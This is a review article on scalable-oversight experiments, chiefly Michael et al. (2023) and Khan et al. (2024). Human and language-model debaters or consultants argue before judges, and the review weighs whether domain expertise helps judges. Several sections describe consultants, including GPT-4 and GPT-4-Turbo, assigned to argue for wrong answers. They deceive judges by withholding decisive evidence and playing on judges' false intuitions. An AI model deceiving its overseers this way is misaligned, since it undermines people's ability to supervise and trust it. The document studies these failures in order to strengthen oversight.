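# Domain experts and lay people as judges in AI debate and consultancy experiments

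## How the experiments work and what "expert" means in them

Debate and consultancy experiments study how well a person, called the judge, can tell whether an answer is right after hearing from someone who knows more about the question, usually an AI system but sometimes another person. In a debate, the judge reads two opposing arguments. In a consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Researchers have run both on questions about short stories and graduate-level science, mostly to find out which procedure produces more correct verdicts. The experiments also bear on whether judges who know the subject are better at rejecting wrong answers than judges who don't, though few test this directly.

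The practical problem comes from how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warn that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, call the general problem scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The problem also arises outside training. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

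### Debate and consultancy, step by step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than maintaining one. In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and writes down a probability for each. Two debaters, randomly assigned opposite answers, write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters take turns. The debaters can quote short passages from a source text, and the interface highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can rely on them. At each turn, the judge revises the probabilities and can ask questions. The judge ends the debate when another round no longer seems worthwhile.

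The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for length, a judge scores −1 for ending at 50%, about −0.15 for ending at 90% on the correct answer, and about −3.3 for ending at 90% on the wrong answer. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting what they really believe. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability on that debater's answer, so debaters can raise their score only by persuading the judge.

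Other experiments use different formats. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), both debaters wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, and the transcript could not exceed 900 words. Some judges could intervene between rounds, while others only read the finished transcript.

In consultancy, the judge still sees both answers, but a single consultant replaces the two debaters, arguing for one answer and taking the judge's questions. At the end, the judge accepts the consultant's answer or picks the other. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word and quotation limits so that a round of consultancy contained as much argument as a round of debate. But the judge no longer hears from an opponent with a reason to point out what the consultant has left out. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.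 Michael and colleagues chose the side at random, while Khan and colleagues ran every question with the consultant arguing for each answer in turn and averaged the results.

For the sake of measurement, consultancy experiments have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human ratings, which might gradually lead a model to argue persuasively for falsehoods. A consultant told to defend the wrong answer does so from the start. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still uses consultancy as a stand-in for that kind of training. The even split also makes consultancy comparable to debate, where the judge has no hint beforehand of which side is right. In a reply to Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), a post that argues for a different baseline, one of the researchers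 behind the consultancy experiments explained that if the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always deferring, without supervising anything. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds that an even split gives an experiment equal statistical power to detect differences when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

Assigning the consultant an answer to defend makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this about their own comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) are blunter in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, where they argue that finding debate better than consultancy amounts to finding that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half of the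 time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids the problem by testing whether a critic helps a weaker judge grade an answer that a stronger model has already given, so nobody is assigned an answer to defend.

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. Roger defines it as a training method in which the model picks a side and justifies it, a less knowledgeable judge estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and the model receives that estimate as its reward. If the truth is easier to argue for convincingly, even a deceptive model gets the most reward by telling it. Kenton and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any consultancy in which the model picks its side, with or without this training. A commenter on Roger's post doubted that the truth is easier to argue for when the judge lacks expertise. The commenter could produce plausible arguments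 that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and expected a judge who saw only one of them to accept it. A judge who had studied mathematics would probably reject the false argument, which is the kind of protection one would hope to get from knowing the subject.

### Who counts as an expert

In much of this literature, an "expert" is someone who has read the story that the questions are about. Khan and colleagues call their debaters experts because they have the text of a science-fiction story, and their judges non-experts because they don't, while stressing that the model judges are otherwise as capable. Their "expert judge" is a judge who has the text. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the experts were people from New York University, most of them undergraduates on its debating team, who had just read the story. They had practice in arguing but no training in a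 subject that the questions were about.

A domain expert has advanced training in the subject of the question, as a physician does for a question about a diagnosis or a chemist for one about a reaction mechanism, while a lay judge has none. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a design based on this difference, called sandwiching. Lay people work with a model that is more capable than they are at some task but less capable than domain experts. They try to get expert-quality work out of the model without expert help, and the experts provide the standard for judging the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code supervise a coding model, and software engineers provide the standard.

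Actual experiments often leave out the domain experts. Bowman and colleagues replaced them with the answers marked correct in existing multiple-choice datasets. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to website planning in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, and in the large-scale tests they used language models in place of both the lay users and the expert graders.

Validators answer each test question independently to establish how hard it is and whether the answer key is right. How much they know varies a great deal between datasets. For QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories, validators only needed to read well. Michael and colleagues took questions from its hard subset, which most validators got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but every validator without a time limit got right.

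GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, required its expert validators to hold or be working towards a doctorate in the relevant field. Its "non-expert" validators tried the questions with free use of the web. The blog post *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark* describes them as PhD candidates in other fields, so they were hardly lay people. A chemist attempting a physics question could count as a non-expert in GPQA, whereas Khan and colleagues' definition of an expert includes a student who has spent an hour reading a space adventure.

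The validators matter because these experiments count a judge's answer as an error if it differs from the answer key. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. If the key is wrong, a judge who knows the subject can choose the right answer and have it counted as an error.

### Missing information and missing subject knowledge

A judge may lack information that the adviser has, or may lack the training to assess information they can see. Withholding a source text from the judge, known as a hidden-text design, creates only a lack of information. An astrophysicist who has not read a space adventure is no better placed than anyone else to say why a character in it lied to his captain. Michael and colleagues chose fiction for this reason, and in 91% of their debates the judge did start close to even, with a probability between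 45% and 55%.

This kind of gap also shrinks as the debaters present evidence. Michael and colleagues observe that in an endless debate the debaters could reveal the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as they did. They penalize long debates partly to prevent this. A gap in subject knowledge is harder to close. A lay judge can read a whole genuine page of a quantum chemistry textbook and still be no better able to say whether it supports the answer.

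Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they address only "a limited notion of expertise gap", and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information. Khan and colleagues also note that their method relies heavily on verified quotations. Without them, a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of the story that supports its answer, and the judge would have no way to find out. On a science question, a model may use knowledge from its training that no tool can easily cite or check.

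Kenton and colleagues tried to study the two gaps separately. In some tasks, the advisers had an article that the judge could not see. In others, the judge and advisers had the same materials, so any gap had to come from knowledge, skill or reasoning. They used GPQA both ways, with a hidden article that explained the answer and with no article. But their judges were language models, many weaker than the advisers, and a weak model is a doubtful stand-in for a lay person. It may know more chemistry than most people but fail to follow an argument that most people could.

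Some experimenters try to keep subject knowledge out of their studies. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each of their two groups of five because that person's unaided score was far above everyone else's, and sandwiching assumes that participants lack something the model can supply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* controls for judges who already know the answer, so that any improvement can be attributed to the debate. This makes sense for testing a protocol, but it removes the people who could best show how much subject knowledge helps a judge.

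### Telling right from wrong, and merely distrusting

Overall accuracy can hide what a judge is doing, so it helps to split it. Let *a* be the share of cases in which a judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is correct, and *w* the share in which the judge accepts it when it is wrong. The second figure is the wrong-side acceptance rate. Discrimination is the difference, *a* − *w*. With only two answers on offer, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the correct one, so the judge is right in a share *a* of the correct cases and 1 − *w* of the wrong ones. When each kind makes up half of the total,

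accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *w*).

Consultancy accuracy therefore equals 0.5 plus half the judge's discrimination. A judge who accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%. A judge who accepts every answer, by always deferring, or rejects every answer has a discrimination of zero and an accuracy of 50%.

Now suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time, and the judges accept and reject answers at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. The judge from the example rejects 30 of the wrong answers but also 95 of the correct ones, which gives an accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 95% for the judge who always defers. At these rates, the judge from the example does better than one who always defers only if the adviser is right less than about 86% of the time.

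| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Discrimination | Accuracy, adviser right 50% of the time | Accuracy, adviser right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 75% | 88.5% |
| Always defers | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| Same judge, more suspicious | 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 75% | 70.5% |
| Same judge, better at spotting errors | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 90% | 90% |

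Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make a similar point with a deliberately silly protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks its answer and the judge always believes it. They argue that because current models mostly tell the truth, OpenTrust would beat any serious protocol on accuracy when a weak judge faces a strong model, even though it provides no supervision. They propose comparing the probability a judge gives the true answer when an agent argues for it with the probability the judge gives the false answer when an agent argues for that one. Their measure is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, whereas discrimination is the difference between two acceptance rates.

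For the same reason, researchers testing whether subject knowledge helps judges have to look at cases in which the adviser is wrong. Suppose that training in the subject reduces how often a judge accepts a wrong answer from 40% to 10% and changes nothing else. With an adviser who is right half the time, the judge's accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, which a modest experiment could detect. With an adviser who is right 95% of the time, it rises only from 88.5% to 90%, which a researcher looking only at overall accuracy could easily miss.

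Judges who believe that the adviser is usually right will tend to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, so results from an even split of right and wrong answers may not carry over to an adviser with a good record. The wrong answers in the experiments may also differ from a model's unintentional mistakes. Recchia and colleagues note that a model told to defend a false answer may do it badly, especially after training that rewarded truthfulness. A judge who spots a poorly defended false answer may not catch an unintentional mistake.

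The more suspicious judge in the table accepts half as many wrong answers as before, but also rejects many correct answers that were previously accepted, and discrimination is unchanged. Reporting only the acceptance rate for wrong answers would make this look like better judgment. If domain experts reject more wrong answers than lay judges do, they may know what is wrong with those answers, or they may just be harder to persuade of anything. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the experts' acceptance rate for correct answers as well.

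## Human debaters and a hidden story: the New York University experiment of 2023

The first experiments with debate on QuALITY questions found no benefit from it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online crowdworkers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds to look at the full story alone, the story with the excerpts both writers had picked, or the story with the excerpts and the arguments. For the largest group of questions, about half of the total, accuracy rose from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3% with the excerpts, but was 71.7% when the arguments were added.

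Nobody in that experiment had to answer an opponent, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to rebut the original arguments. The 16 judges were the more accurate half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes for each judgment, again with the story open, and they could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers between 13% and 14% of the time with or without the arguments.

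Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, used the same dataset as the earlier experiment but changed most of the procedure. Their judges could not open the story. Michael and colleagues suspect that the earlier judges learned enough from skimming it to pay little attention to the arguments. Debates had no fixed length, so debaters always had to allow for a reply, and judges could ask questions.

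Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments improve on reading the story in a hurry, which already gave judges about two correct answers in three. Michael and colleagues asked whether judges who cannot see the story do better with debate than with consultancy. These judges can otherwise only guess, so almost any honest information will help them. Because the comparisons differ, the positive result from Michael and colleagues is compatible with the earlier negative ones.

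### Participants, questions and sessions

The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team, six members of the research team and one master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The same people served as debaters and as judges, so a student who had read one story could be the "expert" on it and the "non-expert" on the next.

Michael and colleagues used QuALITY's hard questions about science-fiction stories, dropping any that could be answered from a sentence or two of the text. They paired each correct answer with the wrong option that validators had most often named as the best distractor. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation, so two debaters could quote at most about 1.8% of an average-length story in one round. No participant judged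 more than one question about the same story.

Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, and a leaderboard ranked them by average logarithmic score. The penalty for continuing was mild enough that, for a judge at 90% confidence, another round was worth the penalty if it would raise that confidence by two percentage points.

Between February and August 2023, the participants completed 413 sessions in four conditions. The judge was always a person, while the debaters or consultant were either people or GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

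| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The main finding, a ten-point lead for human debate over human consultancy, is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). One more wrong verdict among the 154 debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. A second analysis that allowed for differences between individual judges gave p = 0.049. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two procedures.

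Debate led even though its judges saw less of the story, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancy. Human consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters together, and their sessions lasted longer. Debate's lead probably comes from who picks the quotations, because in a debate someone has a reason to quote the passage that the other side would rather leave out. Michael and colleagues add that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need less evidence for each claim.

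### When the consultant argued for the wrong answer

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer, whom Michael and colleagues call dishonest, deceived the judge 40% of the time (the wrong-side acceptance rate). Consultants' sides were assigned at random, so about half of the consultancies should have been dishonest. The overall accuracy of 74% therefore implies that judges accepted about 88% of correct answers, which gives a discrimination of about 0.48.

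When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges accepted 74% of the correct answers it argued for and 13% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.61. They were therefore right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the correct one (74%). Judges were better at telling GPT-4's correct answers from its wrong ones than they were with human consultants, but they were also more suspicious of it. They accepted about 44% of all the answers it argued for, compared with roughly 64% for human consultants.

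Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, had strong evidence that it was arguing for the wrong one. When GPT-4 was honest, the judge had no lie to catch and could remain doubtful. The explanation is plausible, but each percentage comes from only about 38 sessions, and the gap between 87% and 74% amounts to about five verdicts. Michael and colleagues also note that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar, in which case a model without such training could be much harder to catch.

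GPT-4 was a weak debater too. It quoted less than half as much per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated passages the judge had already seen, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much lower on how well it answered its opponent's points.

### How far judges could trust their own confidence

To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues sorted the final judgments into bands ten percentage points wide and compared the stated confidence in each band with the share of judgments that were right. The average gap was 0.11 in human debates and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other conditions. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

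This overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. A judge who ended every session immediately at 50% would have scored −1, and the average judge did better than that only in human debates. In human consultancies the average was −1.24, of which the penalty for length explains at most about 0.2. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have scored about −0.83 before the penalty. The judges could usually pick the right answer after a consultancy, but their probabilities scored no better than reporting 50% every time because some of their most confident verdicts were wrong.

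### Why judges reached the wrong verdict

Michael and colleagues went through every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each case counts for about four percentage points. These were the main causes:

| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
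| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side made poor use of the evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition of the judge's | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 8% | 25% |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 4% | 8% |
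| Question or answer was faulty | 4% | 13% |

When a consultancy failed, it was typically because the consultant withheld evidence. One of the transcripts Michael and colleagues chose as illustrations concerns *The Cool War*, a story in which a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own scheme. The second answer is correct. In the human debate, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car for others to find, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

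In the consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the first answer and never mentioned the planted invoice. The judge asked for the evidence on the other side, a plot summary, and the story's opening and closing lines. After the consultant's eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence might still be hidden. The consultant had also repeatedly cited the real alliance between the Soviet Union and Cuba, and the judge's knowledge of Cold War history, if anything, pointed to the wrong answer.

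Judges in debates could hear the decisive evidence from the honest debater, if that debater found it and the judge took it in. In nearly half of the failed debates, the honest debater had used the story poorly, and in more than a third, the judge had missed a clear argument. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could challenge their latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues think requiring one more round in these cases would be an easy remedy.

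They conclude that debate has more room to improve than consultancy, because better debaters would make fewer mistakes while better consultants would hide more. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers knew the correct answer when they assigned the causes, and it is easy to call an overlooked quotation a blunder in hindsight. They also acknowledge that a more skilled honest debater would face a more skilled dishonest one. Accuracy in debate was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with human debaters, while accuracy in consultancy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with human consultants. These differences fit their prediction, but neither was statistically significant.

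Later experiments tested the prediction with language models of varying persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that a model judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

### Some people judged better than others

The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck, since these judges were picked out after the results were known. A statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted to the results gives more cautious estimates. A judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation below average in about 80%.

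The same model gives a far wider spread for consultancies with GPT-4, from about 97% for the better judge to 52% for the worse one. These figures are rough because the judges had only 76 sessions between them. One plausible reason for a wide spread is that some judges knew how to question a language model. In feedback sessions, participants advised one another to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, which might give away the correct answer, and to ask it directly about the answer it was not defending.

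Judges could not rely on knowledge of the subject, because the stories were fiction they had not read. Their confidence nearly always began close to 50%. A good judge had to notice what an adviser was avoiding. In a consultancy about the story *Muck Man*, the question was what people mainly gained from having their bodies altered for life on other planets. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

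Verified quotations had numbers showing their position in the text. The judge noticed a gap between two of them and insisted on seeing the missing words, which were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge finished 90% sure of the correct answer.

In the earlier one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that crowdworkers who did well with only the story also tended to do well when they had arguments to read (a correlation of 0.43). General reading skill probably helps in both tasks. It may help on science questions too, so anyone comparing chemists with lay people as judges would need to allow for the possibility that the chemists could also be better at reading arguments.

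### How good could a judge have been?

A perfect judge might still have scored below 100%, because the answer key contains mistakes and some questions are open to argument. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) set the key by majority vote, mainly among crowdworkers who had read the full text. The majority overruled the question writer's answer in about 4% of cases. When three new readers answered each question in a sample, their majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of all the sampled questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

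Michael and colleagues used only hard questions on which all the original validators with unlimited time had agreed, so they expected the highest achievable accuracy to be above 89%. To estimate it, they asked the debaters, who had read the story, to rate after each session how correct the official answer was, from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). Debaters gave a 3, meaning that the two answers were equally defensible, in 10% of cases. They gave a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in 2%. If a judge gets half of the questions rated 3 right and nearly all of the lower-rated ones wrong, the highest achievable accuracy is about 92.5%. Judges of human debates reached 84%, which is 8.5 points lower.

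The true ceiling may be higher, because judges had to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, which is possible even for a bad question. One question asked for the specialties of two doctors in a story called *Rx*. The text gives them as medicine and surgery, but the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", so even someone who knew the story perfectly would have had to guess. One debater admitted at once that both options were wrong and then argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. The judge chose "Unknown" with 60% confidence, which counted as correct.

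The error analysis also suggests that 92.5% is too low. If faulty and debatable questions caused wrong verdicts in 7.5% of debates, they should account for 11 or 12 errors in the 154 debates, but Michael and colleagues attributed only three to a bad question. The ratings also came from people who had just argued for one of the answers, which may have biased them. Any attentive reader can check the answer key for a story, but checking the science questions in GPQA takes specialists, who disagree more often.

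In their two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that some questions about the stories, such as those about mood, were matters of interpretation where both options could be right and one was only better or more complete. They suspected that these questions made reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate. A judge who hears a good case for each option and stays near 50% has understood the question well but gets no credit for it.

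### What limits the result

Michael and colleagues collected the four kinds of session under different conditions. Human debates began in February 2023, consultancy in June, and sessions with AI debaters in July. The mix of participants changed with their availability. By the time consultancy began, most participants had plenty of practice with debate and little with consultancy, which could have favoured debate. But they were learning to be better dishonest consultants as well as better judges. Some stories and questions were also used more than once, so the sessions were not fully independent, although verdicts on the same story or question varied about as much as verdicts overall.

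The experiment used only fiction, which limits how far its results apply to other subjects. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers acknowledged this limit and described a judge who has not read the story as a stand-in for a non-expert. Michael and colleagues warn that some expertise, such as an intuition built up over many cases, may not be possible to convey through quotations.

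Finally, the judges had no opinion to defend. Michael and colleagues say they did not test how debate works on people who already hold strong views or tend to favour evidence for what they believe. The judges later recruited for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did hold views on the topic, some of them mistaken. Judges trained in the subject of a question will usually have a view as well, and the New York experiment cannot show whether that view would protect them from a persuasive consultant or make them slower to accept a correct answer they had not expected.

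## Language-model debaters and paid judges: the QuALITY experiment of 2024

Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when people did the arguing, but not when GPT-4 did. A few months later, Khan and colleagues tried the same kind of question with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and a method for picking its most persuasive arguments. They found that debate between models worked better than consultancy. Their experiment had many more judgments than the one in New York, and its judges were instead paid online workers with no background in debating.

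### Debaters, questions and judges

GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters and the consultant, with access to the whole story, which the judges did not have. In each of three rounds, a debater could write up to 150 words and a consultant up to 300, so judges had the same amount to read either way. Khan and colleagues introduced these limits partway through their trials to check that debate was not outperforming consultancy just because its transcripts were longer.

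A program compared each quotation with the story, and the judges saw exact matches in green and other quotations in yellow. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could only quote. The debaters' own words mainly helped the one defending the wrong answer.

As in the New York experiment, the judges answered hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories by choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

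Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. The researchers asked for fluent English and good general reasoning. In the first week, the recruits practised on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 hard questions about stories without feedback. The researchers then dropped the quarter of recruits who agreed least with the others, and everyone whose written explanations they considered poor, which left 21 judges.

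The researchers selected judges by agreement, without checking who had been right, because debate is supposed to work on questions that have no answer key. When they later ranked the judges by accuracy, the order was very similar. Selecting by agreement works if most people are usually right, as they were here. On a hard chemistry question that most lay people get wrong, the same rule could remove the only chemist in the group.

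The judges spent five weeks on smaller trials before the test phase, in which they made 953 judgments on 47 new questions. Each judge saw a question only once, either as a debate or as a consultancy. In the static versions, the judge read a finished transcript. For static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the consultant questions on the judge's behalf. In the interactive versions, the judge could write to the debaters or consultant between rounds. The models produced a new transcript every time, so two judges never read the same debate.

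### What the judges got right

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

For human judges, debate's lead over consultancy was clear in the static versions (p = 0.001) and marginal in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). The 953 judgments came from only 21 people and 47 questions, so they carry less information than 953 independent ones would. But Khan and colleagues' earlier trials used other questions and several versions of the debaters, and debate also beat consultancy in every trial that tested both. Human accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%.

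The 60% figure for people without help is less reliable because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, for which judges saw only the question and the two answers. Some of the 28-point gain from debate could therefore come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. The 60% is also above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because judges could sometimes tell from the wording which answer was right.

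### When the consultant was wrong

In consultancies, human judges were 78% accurate, which corresponds to a discrimination of 0.56. Khan and colleagues report that the judges did worse when the consultant defended the wrong answer. In those cases, the judges must therefore have accepted the wrong answer between 22% and 44% of the time. The rate would be 22% if they had done equally well whichever answer the consultant defended, and 44% if they had accepted every correct answer.

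Even the lower figure is well above the 13% that Michael and colleagues found when GPT-4 was the consultant. GPT-4-Turbo, with its most persuasive arguments selected, seems to have been better than GPT-4 at convincing judges of wrong answers, although the two groups of judges also differed. The 21 judges' accuracy varied most when the consultant was wrong, and much less in debates.

The model judge could hardly tell right consultants from wrong ones. Its accuracy of 54% gives a discrimination of just 0.08. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Together, these figures suggest that it almost always deferred to the consultant, accepting about 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones.

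Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, found the same weakness. It ran the original code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection for persuasiveness. In consultancy, the judge accepted 97.5% of the correct answers and 67.5% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.30. Its consultancy accuracy was therefore 65%, not the 57.5% that Fleming reports as the average. In debates, the judge answered 82.5% of the questions correctly, one question fewer than when it could read the story.

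Khan and colleagues also reviewed all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant, and in 14% the judge agreed with the consultant without any plausible evidence. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question.

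A judge's own false intuition contributed to only 3% of the failed consultancies and 5% of the failed debates, compared with 24% and 29% in New York. The two teams may have applied the label differently. But 81% of the 16 judges who filled in a feedback form said they relied mainly on quotations, so what they already knew would have had little influence.

### Confidence, and the chance to ask questions

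The judges stated their confidence in steps of five percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. During training, many of them misunderstood the scoring and thought they should be as confident as possible, so Khan and colleagues had all the judges complete an online calibration exercise. The researchers then measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored better in debates than in consultancies.

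The judges were underconfident in debates. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their static debate judgments, and 94% of those were correct. Since their overall accuracy was 88%, they were right about 77% of the time even when they were less confident. The New York judges had been overconfident when they reported confidence above 90%, but some of that difference may come from this experiment's 95% cap on confidence, which ruled out the near-certain verdicts where mistakes matter most.

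Combining several judges' verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different debate, so it is unclear whether this mostly made up for careless reading or for weak arguments.

Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions allow a judge to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Later tests with model judges found no benefit either. Fleming's judge was right in 75% of interactive debates and got three more questions right in static ones, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports no significant effect in preliminary tests. This may be because the opposing debater already raises the objections a judge would want answered.

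### An "expert judge" is one who has read the story

The 92.5% in the table is the accuracy of what Khan and colleagues call the expert judge, a language model of the same kind as the other judges but with access to the full story. Without the story or any help, the model was right 48% of the time. Access to the story raised accuracy by about 44 points, and debate recovered roughly 60% of that gain.

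Khan and colleagues did not ask any people to read the stories and answer the questions. Their human comparison was the 89% that QuALITY's creators reported for annotators who had read the text. The figure for debate was 88%, so hearing a debate seems to be almost as good as reading the story.

The two figures are not comparable, however. The annotators chose among four answers and the judges between two, so guessing would have given the annotators 25% and the judges 50%. The 89% also covers hard questions in general. Khan and colleagues, like the New York team, kept only those that every validator with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they treat the 89% as a lower bound. It is therefore unknown how far human judges fell short of people who had read the stories.

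Neither figure measures the effect of training in a subject. To measure it, an experimenter would have to give specialists and lay people the same materials and arguments and compare their verdicts.

The design deliberately keeps out the judge's own knowledge. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had tried debate on ordinary test questions with no hidden text. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate was less accurate on nine of ten benchmarks than asking the model directly. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker model, Claude 2, the judge did no better than without the debate. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge who knows something about a question can ignore the transcript, and they recommend hidden texts because these force the judge to rely on the debaters.

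Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that withholding information is a poor proxy for a difference in capability. They add that even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated to follow. Valentine, who ran the human experiments for Khan and colleagues, agreed in an online reply that QuALITY is a narrow test and that debate needs results in other domains.

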